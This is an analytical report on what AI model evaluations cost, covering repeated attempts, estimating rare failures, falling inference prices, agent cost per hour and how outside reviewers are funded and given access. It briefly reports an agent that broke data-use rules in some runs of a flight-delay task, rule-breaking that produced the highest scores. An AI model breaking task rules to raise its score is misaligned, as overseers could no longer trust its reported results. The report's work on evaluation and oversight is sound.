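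The tasks in an existing benchmark are already written, so using more of them adds no writing cost. The best plan under the formula is then to attempt as many tasks as possible once each, and to repeat tasks only after all of them have been used. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Differences between MMLU questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the paper's planning method adds questions first and then different wordings of the prompt.

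METR's tasks are at the other extreme, because it pays skilled people to attempt most of them to measure how long they take. It runs each model six times on each task, or about 1,000 times in total. Even so, METR does not report the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, because that would take many more tasks and make the result more sensitive to broken ones.

Hugging Face estimates that eight attempts per task would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000. A single PaperBench evaluation would go from $9,500 to more than $75,000. For predicting scores on new tasks, eight attempts would reduce the standard error by 25% if the variance between tasks equals the variance between attempts at the same task, and by only 12% at the median ratio in Zhou and colleagues' data. For the score on the benchmark's own tasks, only the variance between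 attempts matters, and the standard error would fall by 65%. Measuring pass^8 requires at least eight attempts per task.

### Behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts

In 10 of the 312 runs on the flight-delay task, the agent broke the rules about which data it could use, and those ten included the seven highest scores. At that rate, three runs would have about a 9% chance of including a violation. Much rarer failures can still matter once a model is widely used, since a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day at a million requests a day.

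If a behaviour has probability p per attempt, the chance of N clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)^N. A reviewer can exclude that rate with 95% confidence once this chance falls to 5%, which happens at

```
N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p
```

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. These would cost about $113,000 at $3.76 each, the average cost per task for Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort on the Intelligence Index of 1 September 2026. At Fable 5.2's November average of $26.54, they would cost about $796,000. A single failure would raise the number of attempts needed to about 47,000. The result also holds only for the kinds of requests in the test, and only if the grader recognises every failure.

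Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast rare failures from much smaller samples. They start from the chance that a particular request produces the behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. They convert each probability p into a score s = −log(−log p), because the upper tail of these scores often follows a simple pattern:

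```
log( share of requests that score above s ) ≈ a × s + b
```

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it. To forecast the worst of 100,000 requests, they find the score that only one request in 100,000 should exceed, then convert it back into a probability.

The main test used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when 900 requests were used to forecast for 90,000. But the average error across the main test was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is dangerous because it understates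 the risk.

The largest extrapolation was three orders of magnitude, well short of the billions of requests popular models receive. Jones and colleagues also assumed the test requests resembled those in real use, although attackers may change their approach. Because the line depends on only ten requests, a different sample can shift the forecast considerably.

The method may not save money on a reasoning model. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues directly calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model. This is hard to do when the answer depends on a chain of thought that varies between attempts. A reviewer could instead sample each request many times, as they did in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using at least 100 outputs per request. At $3.76 per attempt, 100 attempts at each of 1,000 requests would cost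 $376,000, more than three times the price of the 30,000 clean attempts. But the reviewer would also learn something about the worst requests in a much larger deployment.

Another approach makes the failures more common and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sampled from that version, and gave each harmful output a weight:

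```
weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version
```

One way to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers is to sample from an unsafe version of it and correct for the difference in probability. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all samples estimates the original model's failure rate. About 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000, and the method generally needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as direct testing.

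Angell and colleagues tested this on small open models. The method requires access to a model's internals, which an outside reviewer using an API doesn't have. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a further risk that if the unsafe version seldom produces a kind of failure that the original does, a few samples can receive enormous weights and make the estimate unreliable. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the unsafe version by sampling only from the original model and devoting more of the budget to partly written outputs that seem to be heading towards a failure. Reviewers would still need to stop a model partway and continue from the same point, which may be impossible when a provider hides the chain of thought.

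## Will falling prices solve the problem?

The cost of running the newest model at its best has been rising, even though Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score with whichever model does it most cheaply falls 13-fold in a year. If the price of Claude Fable 5.2 fell that fast, the $796,000 needed to rule out a one-in-10,000 failure in it would drop to about $61,000 after a year. But Epoch AI's estimate is weak evidence of how any particular model's price will change, and by then reviewers will mostly want to test a newer model.

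### The price of a fixed score

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures how fast the cost of a given level of performance is falling on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. It fixes a score and finds the lowest cost of reaching it at each date. Since 2023, this minimum cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter. At that rate, 7.9% of the original cost (0.53⁴) remains after a year, a 13-fold fall.

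How fast the price of a given score falls depends on the subject and on how recently a model first reached that score. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles. When a model first reaches a score, the price falls 66% per quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls 32% per quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge extra, until competition and better technology lower the price.

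One of their examples is the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could do this for 30 cents per question. (They call the model o3 but give o3-mini's release date.) Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents per question, which they calculate as a 725-fold fall.

Some of that fall probably came from a single price cut. Woolf (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that OpenAI announced Luna on 26 June 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, then cut both prices by 80% on 30 July. "Just under 18 months" fits the July date better than the June one. At Luna's original price, the fall would have been about 145-fold. Woolf adds that without the cut, Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost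 per task.

*The Price of Progress*, the study of benchmarking costs, holds performance constant with a regression:

```
log( cost of running the benchmark ) = a + b × logit( score ) + c × time

logit( score ) = ln( score / (1 − score) )
```

The logit stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, where an extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient c is the yearly change in log cost among models with the same score. The main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost. These are the results in the March 2026 version, with data from April 2024 to November 2025:

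| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | Data points | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME (practice version) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 | 1.6-fold |

The paper sums this up as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, which covers a longer period and a different set of benchmarks, is close to the AIME result. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, the only one of the three benchmarks that tests agents, is much less certain. Its interval includes values below 1, which would mean that costs rose.

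Competition accounts for part of the fall in prices. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. The cost of reaching a given score with these models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold a year on AIME. Hardware of a given performance became about 30% cheaper each year, so better algorithms account for the remaining gain of roughly threefold a year.

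Customers get most of these savings by switching to new models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that the list prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Adjusted for the rising capability of the models on sale, the price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%). All of that decline came from new models that were more capable but cost about as much per token as the ones they surpassed.

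A 40 percent annual fall in prices is far slower than a 13-fold one, but the two figures measure different things. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, while Epoch AI follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Price per token also leaves out any saving from newer models using fewer tokens. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish any fall. But the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, and the data included only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest in Epoch AI's study, so they can't be used to test that study's result.

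A reviewer who has to report on a particular model can't switch to a cheaper one. Unless the developer makes a price cut like Luna's, waiting a year to test that model would save about 7% on average.

### Cost-of-pass and the cost of a test

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine price and performance in one number, the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

```
cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / chance of success
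```

A model that succeeds with probability R needs 1/R independent attempts on average to get its first success. At $10 per attempt and a 20% chance of success, the cost-of-pass is $50. If the model never succeeds, the cost-of-pass is infinite.

For each problem, Erol and colleagues take the lowest cost-of-pass among the available models and a human expert, which keeps the figure finite when every model fails. On difficult mathematics, this minimum halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. The rate varied a lot between benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* lists their results as yearly falls of 24.5-fold on MATH 500 and 3.2-fold on the 2024 AIME problems.

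Cost-of-pass is useful to a customer who can recognise a correct answer and stop there. A reviewer usually sets the number of attempts beforehand and pays for all of them. If a new model succeeds 40% of the time instead of 20%, at the same $10 per attempt, cost-of-pass falls from $50 to $25. But a reviewer who runs 1,000 attempts still pays $10,000, and saves money only if each attempt gets cheaper.

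The measure also gives a way to interpret a test in which the model never succeeds. After N failures in a row on one task, a reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the chance of success is below about 3/N, by the same rule that applies to rare failures. Therefore

```
cost-of-pass > cost of one attempt × N / 3 = total spent / 3
```

A reviewer who spends $3,000 on a task without a success can conclude that a success costs more than about $1,000. The reviewer would have to spend $30,000 to show that it costs more than $10,000.

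### The price of the best score

*The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running the best-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell. Both can happen at once if, for example, computation becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much of it. The best score then costs 10 times as much as before.

In the November 2026 releases on the Intelligence Index, Claude Fable 5.2 cost twice as much per task as its predecessor and scored higher, while GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra for about 15% of the cost.

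The 3- to 18-fold range comes from seven models for GPQA Diamond and five each for AIME and SWE-bench Verified, because the paper counts only models that set a record. A single unusually expensive model could considerably change a trend drawn from so few models, so the range is a poor basis for forecasting next year's budget.

The paper also estimates how much of the progress on these benchmarks was associated with higher spending. It compares the yearly rise in scores, on the logit scale, before and after adjusting for the cost of running the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, the adjustment reduces the rise from 1.30 to 0.68 a year, so about half of the measured progress was associated with higher inference spending. The share is 19% on SWE-bench Verified and 15% on AIME.

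Those figures cover only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. With all models included, the share on GPQA Diamond is 39%. Among the seven record-setting models, the adjustment makes no difference, though seven is too few to conclude much from. The comparison is also only a correlation, so models that cost more to run may have been better for other reasons, such as more training.

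Running a benchmark on a typical model did not get cheaper either. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant and the cost of running GPQA Diamond increased, because newer models tended to be larger and reason for longer.

### Are agents becoming less affordable?

For agents, there is a dispute about whether costs are rising faster than the amount of work they can do. Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), argued that they probably are. His measure starts from a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time:

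```
hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon / length of that horizon in hours
```

Ord read these costs off a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with its budget per task. Every curve rises steeply and then flattens. The point with the lowest hourly cost is the model's "sweet spot". Ord also marked a saturation point, beyond which a 10% increase in cost extends the horizon by 1% or less.

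At their sweet spots, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (xAI's Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. They cost much more closer to their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The total cost per task therefore rose from about $10 to $240, roughly 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour.

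Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but cautioned that the chart had few models on it, that he had not plotted the costs against release dates, and that METR seemed to have estimated OpenAI's costs from those of o1. Using one model's price for another had already distorted the cost of the o3 preview on ARC-AGI. If METR's estimate used o1's list price, switching to the released o3's June 2025 price would cut the $350 to about $47 an hour, well below the human rate.

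Critics' more basic objection is that Ord divides the budget for long tasks by the length of shorter ones. METR's chart shows the maximum that a model may spend on any one task. A model's 50% horizon depends partly on whether it succeeds at tasks much longer than the horizon, so the maximum has to be high enough to cover those too. Under Ord's method, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours. In METR's data on individual runs, GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of that length cost a median of $1.29. For the models in that data, Ord's method overstates the hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64.

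The same data show no upward trend. Near each model's 50% horizon, successful attempts by recent leading models cost roughly 3% of what a person would be paid for the task. Counting only successes favours the models, since they may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks, but there is no clear rise when failures are included either. The dollar amounts are approximate because METR recorded only total tokens for most runs, not input and output separately. But errors in the prices would have to grow steadily from model to model to hide a real trend, so the critics' argument is stronger.

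Their result fits Redwood Research's distinction between doing larger tasks and spending more on the same task. If each new model needed a higher share of the human cost to do better, progress would depend on increases in spending that can't continue once the agent costs as much as a person. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from doing larger tasks at a similar share of the human cost, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Redwood's charts use invented numbers, so METR's data are the better evidence.

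Reviewers pay in dollars, so their bill rises as tasks get longer, even if an agent's cost stays the same share of a human wage. If an agent costs 3% of a $120 hourly wage, or $3.60 for each hour of human work, running 100 one-hour tasks six times each would cost $2,160. In METR's data for recent models, the 50% horizon doubled about every three months, which is a 16-fold increase in a year. At the same 3%, running 100 tasks at the new horizon of 16 hours six times each would cost $34,560. If the share also doubled, as Ord's reading suggests it might, the cost would be about $69,000.

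Ord's figures are also closer to what a reviewer has to budget than to the cost of an hour of useful work. Reviewers can't know in advance which attempts will succeed, so they have to set a limit that allows for the longest tasks. If half of GPT-5's attempts succeeded for $1.29 each and the other half ran to a $10 limit, the average attempt would cost $5.65, more than four times the cost of a typical success.

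Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a related essay by Ord, argues that high costs don't last. Ord analyzed only models that were among the best available at release, so the analysis could not show how much cheaper the same abilities became later. On FrontierMath, for instance, reaching a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold. Customers who can wait benefit from falling costs, but most reviewers test a model around its release, when its abilities cost the most.

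### What waiting saves and what it gives up

In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier (2025) argues that testing new capabilities thoroughly and on time might cost millions of dollars a year, but that the same capabilities soon become cheap and many more people can use them. A reviewer who waits for the lower price therefore learns about a capability only after it has started to spread.

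Cottier cited price falls of 9- to 900-fold a year, a range from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. That estimate used the price per token, so it did not account for the longer outputs of reasoning models, and Epoch AI now considers it poor evidence for those models. The argument about timing still holds at the slower rates in the newer studies.

Suppose that a new model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack with a 10% chance of success at $100 per attempt, which makes its cost-of-pass $1,000. A test with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each costs $100,000. If the cost of an attempt falls tenfold a year and the chance of success stays the same, then after t years

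```
cost = cost at release × 10^(−t)
```

| Months after release | Cost of the test | Cost of one success | Successes that $10,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $1,000 | 10 |
| 3 | $56,200 | $562 | 18 |
| 6 | $31,600 | $316 | 32 |
| 12 | $10,000 | $100 | 100 |
| 24 | $1,000 | $10 | 1,000 |

Suppose also that a government expects the attack to become common once a success costs $100. Testing the model at release gives the government a year to prepare. Delaying the test by six months saves $68,400 but leaves six months to prepare. After a year, the test costs a tenth as much, but there is no time left to prepare.

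The lower prices in the table are for the cheapest model that can do the same thing at each date. If the reviewer wanted results for the original model, and its list price fell by the average 7%, the test would still cost $93,000 after a year.

If prices fall tenfold each year, a reviewer who wants to be confident that success on one task will still cost more than $100 a year from now has to show that it costs more than $1,000 today. That means spending about $3,000 on attempts without a success. Two years of assurance would take about $30,000, and each additional year costs ten times as much. Even then, a new model could suddenly make the task much easier.

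Prices could fall much faster or slower than assumed here. If the price of a newly reached capability fell by 66% in the first quarter, as on Epoch AI's benchmarks, the $100,000 test would cost $34,000 after three months, but the attack would also be two-thirds cheaper for everyone else. The decline could also slow. Epoch AI notes that models below a certain size may never make good general agents, and that small models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle and may do better on benchmarks than in real use. If prices fell fivefold a year, the test would still cost $20,000 after a year, and the cost of a successful attack would not drop to $100 until about 17 months after release. Waiting would then save less, and a test at release would give five more months of warning.

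## How many evaluations can a reviewer afford?

A reviewer with $100,000 can afford six evaluations, each with 500 tasks and eight attempts per task, if an attempt costs $3.76. That was the average cost per task for Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort in September 2026. Each evaluation takes 4,000 attempts and costs $15,040. At $100 per attempt, a plausible price for a long agentic task, the same budget covers a quarter of one evaluation.

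### What $100,000 buys

The next table prices the same 4,000 attempts at several costs per attempt.

| Cost per attempt | Example | Cost of one evaluation | Evaluations for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.04 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (max), June 2026 | $160 | 625 |
| $1.84 | Average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard | $7,360 | 13 |
| $3.76 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), September 2026 | $15,040 | 6 |
| $26.54 | Claude Fable 5.2 (max), November 2026 | $106,160 | 0.94 |
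| $100 | Illustrative | $400,000 | 0.25 |
| $2,600 | The 19-day MirrorCode attempt | $10.4 million | 0.01 |

The DeepSeek and Claude figures come from different versions of the Intelligence Index, and the later versions have longer tasks. On version 5, Fable 5.1 cost $13.04 per task, so $100,000 would cover one evaluation and most of a second.

In 2022, running 30 language models through HELM, a Stanford University suite with 42 test scenarios, cost roughly $100,000 in total, according to Hugging Face. Today that sum pays for one modest study on a benchmark that needs rented chips. At Hugging Face's estimates per evaluation, testing six models three times each would cost about $99,000 on MLE-bench and $171,000 on PaperBench.

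Reviewers often want to compare several models, and several versions of each. The number of evaluations is then a product:

```
evaluations = models × effort settings × checkpoints

total cost  = evaluations × tasks × attempts per task × cost per attempt
```

A checkpoint is a copy of a model that the developer saves during training. Developers test checkpoints to see how abilities and risks change before a model is finished. The table below starts from the $15,040 evaluation and adds one factor at a time.

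| Plan | Evaluations | Cost if every effort setting costs the same | Cost if low effort costs a tenth of max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 model, max effort | 1 | $15,040 | $15,040 |
| 3 models, max effort | 3 | $45,120 | $45,120 |
| 3 models, 5 effort settings | 15 | $225,600 | $96,700 |
| 3 models, 5 effort settings, 4 checkpoints | 60 | $902,400 | $387,000 |

The last column is more realistic for most benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 cost about a tenth as much at low effort as at max on the Intelligence Index in October, and the column is calculated as if the cost rises by the same factor at each step between them. Adding the four lower settings then roughly doubles the bill instead of multiplying it by five. Each checkpoint, however, costs about as much to test as the finished model.

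EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 small language models called Pythia, or 2,464 in all. Hugging Face cites researchers who noted that evaluating so many checkpoints may cost more than the original training. At $15,040 per checkpoint, evaluating that many for a reasoning model would cost about $37 million.

A reviewer can also cover more models by repeating each task less often. With one attempt per task, an evaluation costs $1,880, so $100,000 pays for 53. But one attempt per task isn't enough to measure pass^8 for any of those models.

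### The most that AISI's experiment could have cost

The token caps in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment determine the maximum number of tokens each model could have used in its ten attempts at 398 tasks. The last column combines the conditions with and without feedback.

| Benchmark | Attempts per model | Cap per attempt | Most tokens per model | Attempts that reached the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
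| SWE-Bench Pro | 1,000 | 30 million | 30.0 billion | 4% |
| HealthBench | 1,000 | 10 million | 10.0 billion | under 1% |
| TerminalBench | 860 | 10 million | 8.6 billion | 24% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1,000 | 5 million | 5.0 billion | 3% |
| FrontierMath | 120 | 10 million | 1.2 billion | 5% |
| Total | 3,980 | | 54.8 billion | 7% |

The price of 54.8 billion tokens depends on how many are output and how many come from the cache. One possible rate comes from AISI's limits for its cybersecurity tasks, which McFadyen and colleagues list as $60 and up to 50 million tokens. An attempt that reaches both limits at once costs $1.20 per million tokens. Another possible rate comes from the 100-turn agent attempt, which used 6 million tokens and cost $9.70 with caching at GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 prices, or $1.62 per million.

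| Assumed price | Per model | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| $1.20 per million tokens (AISI's limits) | $65,800 | $395,000 |
| $1.62 per million tokens (GPT-6 Astra with caching) | $88,600 | $532,000 |

Without caching, the GPT-6 Astra attempt would cost $62, and the ceiling would rise to about $566,000 per model. Both rates in the table assume long agent runs, in which the model mostly rereads its own history. HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam use no tools, so output probably makes up more of their tokens, which would raise the price. The totals also leave out the judge model's tokens.

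The experiment must have cost much less than its ceiling, because only about 7% of attempts ran out of tokens. Most of the others ended when the model found the right answer or kept repeating an earlier answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, which accounts for more than half of the ceiling, 92% of attempts without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer.

The attempts that reached the cap used an average of about 3.5 billion tokens per model across the six models. At $1.20 per million tokens, those attempts alone would cost $4,200, so the actual bill at that rate was between $4,200 and $65,800 per model. A reviewer who set aside $65,800 could have most of it left over, but couldn't safely count on that before seeing how the models behaved.

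Long cybersecurity tasks would add to the maximum cost. AISI has a suite of 71, and McFadyen and colleagues used data from five attempts per task. If each attempt could cost up to $60, five attempts at all 71 tasks would cost at most $21,300 per model.

### A million dollars per query

Signal to Noise's *4 AI Numbers that Surprised Me This Week*, a newsletter from February 2026, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI on the cost of measuring a model's capability when it uses $1 million of inference. Brown argues that accurate evaluations can require dozens of queries on each of hundreds of problems, so the cost might be "billions of dollars for each model release".

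The arithmetic is right. Running 24 queries on each of 100 problems takes 2,400 queries, which would cost $2.4 billion at $1 million per query. At the same price, running 36 queries on each of 300 problems would cost $10.8 billion.

But most of that money would pay for repeats. The table below gives the standard error of the score for several designs, assuming that the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in Miller's example.

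| Problems | Queries per problem | Cost | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 36 | $10.8 billion | 1.7 |
| 100 | 24 | $2.4 billion | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1 | $100 million | 5.0 |
| 20 | 1 | $20 million | 11.2 |

Running each of 100 problems once instead of 24 times saves 96% of the money and widens the standard error from 3 points to 5. Even 20 problems would show whether spending $1 million per attempt turns a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. A rough score would therefore cost tens of millions of dollars, rather than the billions Brown estimates for a precise one. That is still far more than any outside reviewer in this field is known to spend on one model.

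Few tests need to spend $1 million on a query. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets show what well-funded groups could do with a model, while results at low budgets are more relevant to misuse by people with little money. A reviewer worried about ordinary criminals has no reason to spend that much, but one worried about a hostile government might.

Current evaluations stop well below Brown's figure. If every attempt cost as much as the $2,600 MirrorCode attempt, two dozen attempts on each of 100 problems would cost $6.2 million. But a user can easily spend more on a single query. In one of Brown's examples, the user asks Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think the same question ten times and takes the consensus, which costs ten times as much and improves the result on many benchmarks. Someone who can afford to do that with a finished model can exceed whatever budget the reviewer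 tested.

### What reviewers leave untested

METR makes roughly 1,000 attempts to measure a model's time horizon. At $3.76 each, these would cost $3,760, so $100,000 would cover 26 models. At Fable 5.2's average of $26.54, $100,000 would cover three. Both figures are rough, because METR's tasks differ from those in the Intelligence Index and METR often has to restart attempts after technical faults.

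METR doesn't measure every important model. As of May 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. METR attributes the gaps to its "limited capacity" and doesn't cite token prices. Between 3 February and 8 May it published eight new results, which would have taken about 8,000 attempts and cost about $30,000 at $3.76 each, so token costs alone probably don't explain the gaps.

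METR had another problem that more money for attempts would not have fixed. In May it began warning that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents further METR evaluations of public models and reports that the capabilities involved are getting harder to measure.

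The cost of repeated attempts limits the Holistic Agent Leaderboard more directly. By April 2026 it had collected 26,597 attempts and had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability. It spent $40,000 evaluating nine models with one attempt per task. With eight attempts per task, the same amount would have covered only one model.

Academic groups can afford the fewest evaluations. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* cited TechCrunch reporting that academic labs and startups were struggling to reproduce developers' results because reasoning models cost so much to test. Hugging Face notes that one run of the GAIA benchmark can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget.

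Missing information makes it harder to budget for reproducing a score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for the limits used in producing published scores. Of these, 57 gave no cost cap and 34 did not give the number of attempts per task. A reader of those 34 can't tell whether repeating the test would take 500 attempts or 5,000.

Some tests are too large for outsiders to run, even when the developer wants their help. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst case. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work, because few organisations outside major AI laboratories have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. The assessors' comments led to changes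 in the final procedure, but their conclusions still rested on experiments that only OpenAI had run.

### Who pays for outside tests

Developers often cover part of the cost. In November 2025, OpenAI said it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, free API credits or other help with the cost of using its models. Some decline it, and OpenAI says payment never depends on the result.

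Donations fund METR, and according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It does use free access and tokens from developers, including its partners OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

Reviewers depend more on free tokens when they test models at larger inference budgets. If METR had to buy 1,000 attempts at $3.76 each, the total would be $3,760, which a nonprofit could afford. At the $60 limit that AISI set for some of its cybersecurity tasks, 1,000 attempts could cost $60,000, and at the $2,600 of the MirrorCode attempt they would cost $2.6 million. The developer may also be able to provide tokens cheaply, since its own costs can be far below retail prices.

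In autumn 2026, developers began letting some reviewers work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in a developer they assess or depend on it financially. It also provided the team's workspace and equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

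OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers. It will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine models during training, testing and internal use, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

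A reviewer can save a great deal of computation if the developer shares its logs. If the developer has already spent $900,000 on 60 evaluations, the reviewer doesn't have to buy the same attempts again and can use a small budget to check the results that look doubtful. Under such an arrangement, the reviewer can also examine checkpoints, which a developer doesn't normally sell to customers.

But the developer sets the limits of that access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

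METR's first results from Anthropic show how such limits can affect readers. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected the report, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

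METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic's control over information still led to those redactions. Refusing money therefore removes only part of a reviewer's dependence on the developer. Free tokens increase that dependence, because a developer that dislikes a reviewer's conclusions could stop supplying tokens, and the reviewer might not be able to afford the next test at retail prices. The contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 gave the company further control, since assessors had to submit their work for approval before publishing it. Apollo Research's new agreement at least allows it to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work.

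A reviewer can avoid most of these problems by waiting for a model's release and paying the public price. METR has sometimes done this, as when it tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 without their developer's involvement. But results obtained this way come too late to influence the decision to release the model.

### Small for a developer, large for everyone else

Hugging Face assumes that training a leading language model costs $50 million to $100 million, and calls the cost of evaluating it a "rounding error". Repeating the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tests eight times would cost $320,000 for nine models together, which is 0.3% to 0.6% of the cost of training one. On these figures, cost is a poor reason for a developer to skip repeats.

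The same $320,000 is more than three times the budget in the examples above. Hugging Face warns that if only the leading developers can afford reliable results on the most expensive benchmarks, the companies that build AI systems will also be their main judges, unless someone subsidises outsiders. The figures support that concern for long agentic tests with many repeats, but much less for short questions or cheap models, since $100,000 buys 625 evaluations at $0.04 per attempt.

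Evaluation can cost more than training. Evaluating one new design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations for testing scientific models, takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each and costs about $2,400. On Hugging Face's assumption, Brown's $2.4 billion test would cost at least 24 times as much as training the language model.

### When a new version arrives every month

A yearly budget also has to cover every new version of a model. Suppose a reviewer has $100,000 a year for one developer's models. If a new version appears every six months, the reviewer can spend $50,000 on each. If one appears every month, that falls to $8,333.

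The table shows what those amounts buy at the September and November costs per attempt. The standard errors use the same assumption as before about how the chances of success vary. The last column gives the failure rate that the reviewer could rule out with 95% confidence if no attempt showed the failure.

| New version | Cost per attempt | Attempts per version | Attempts per task | Standard error (points) | Failure rate ruled out |
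|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months | $3.76 | 13,298 | 26.6 | 1.3 | 1 in 4,400 |
| Every month | $3.76 | 2,216 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1 in 740 |
| Every six months | $26.54 | 1,884 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 1 in 630 |
| Every month | $26.54 | 314 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 1 in 100 |

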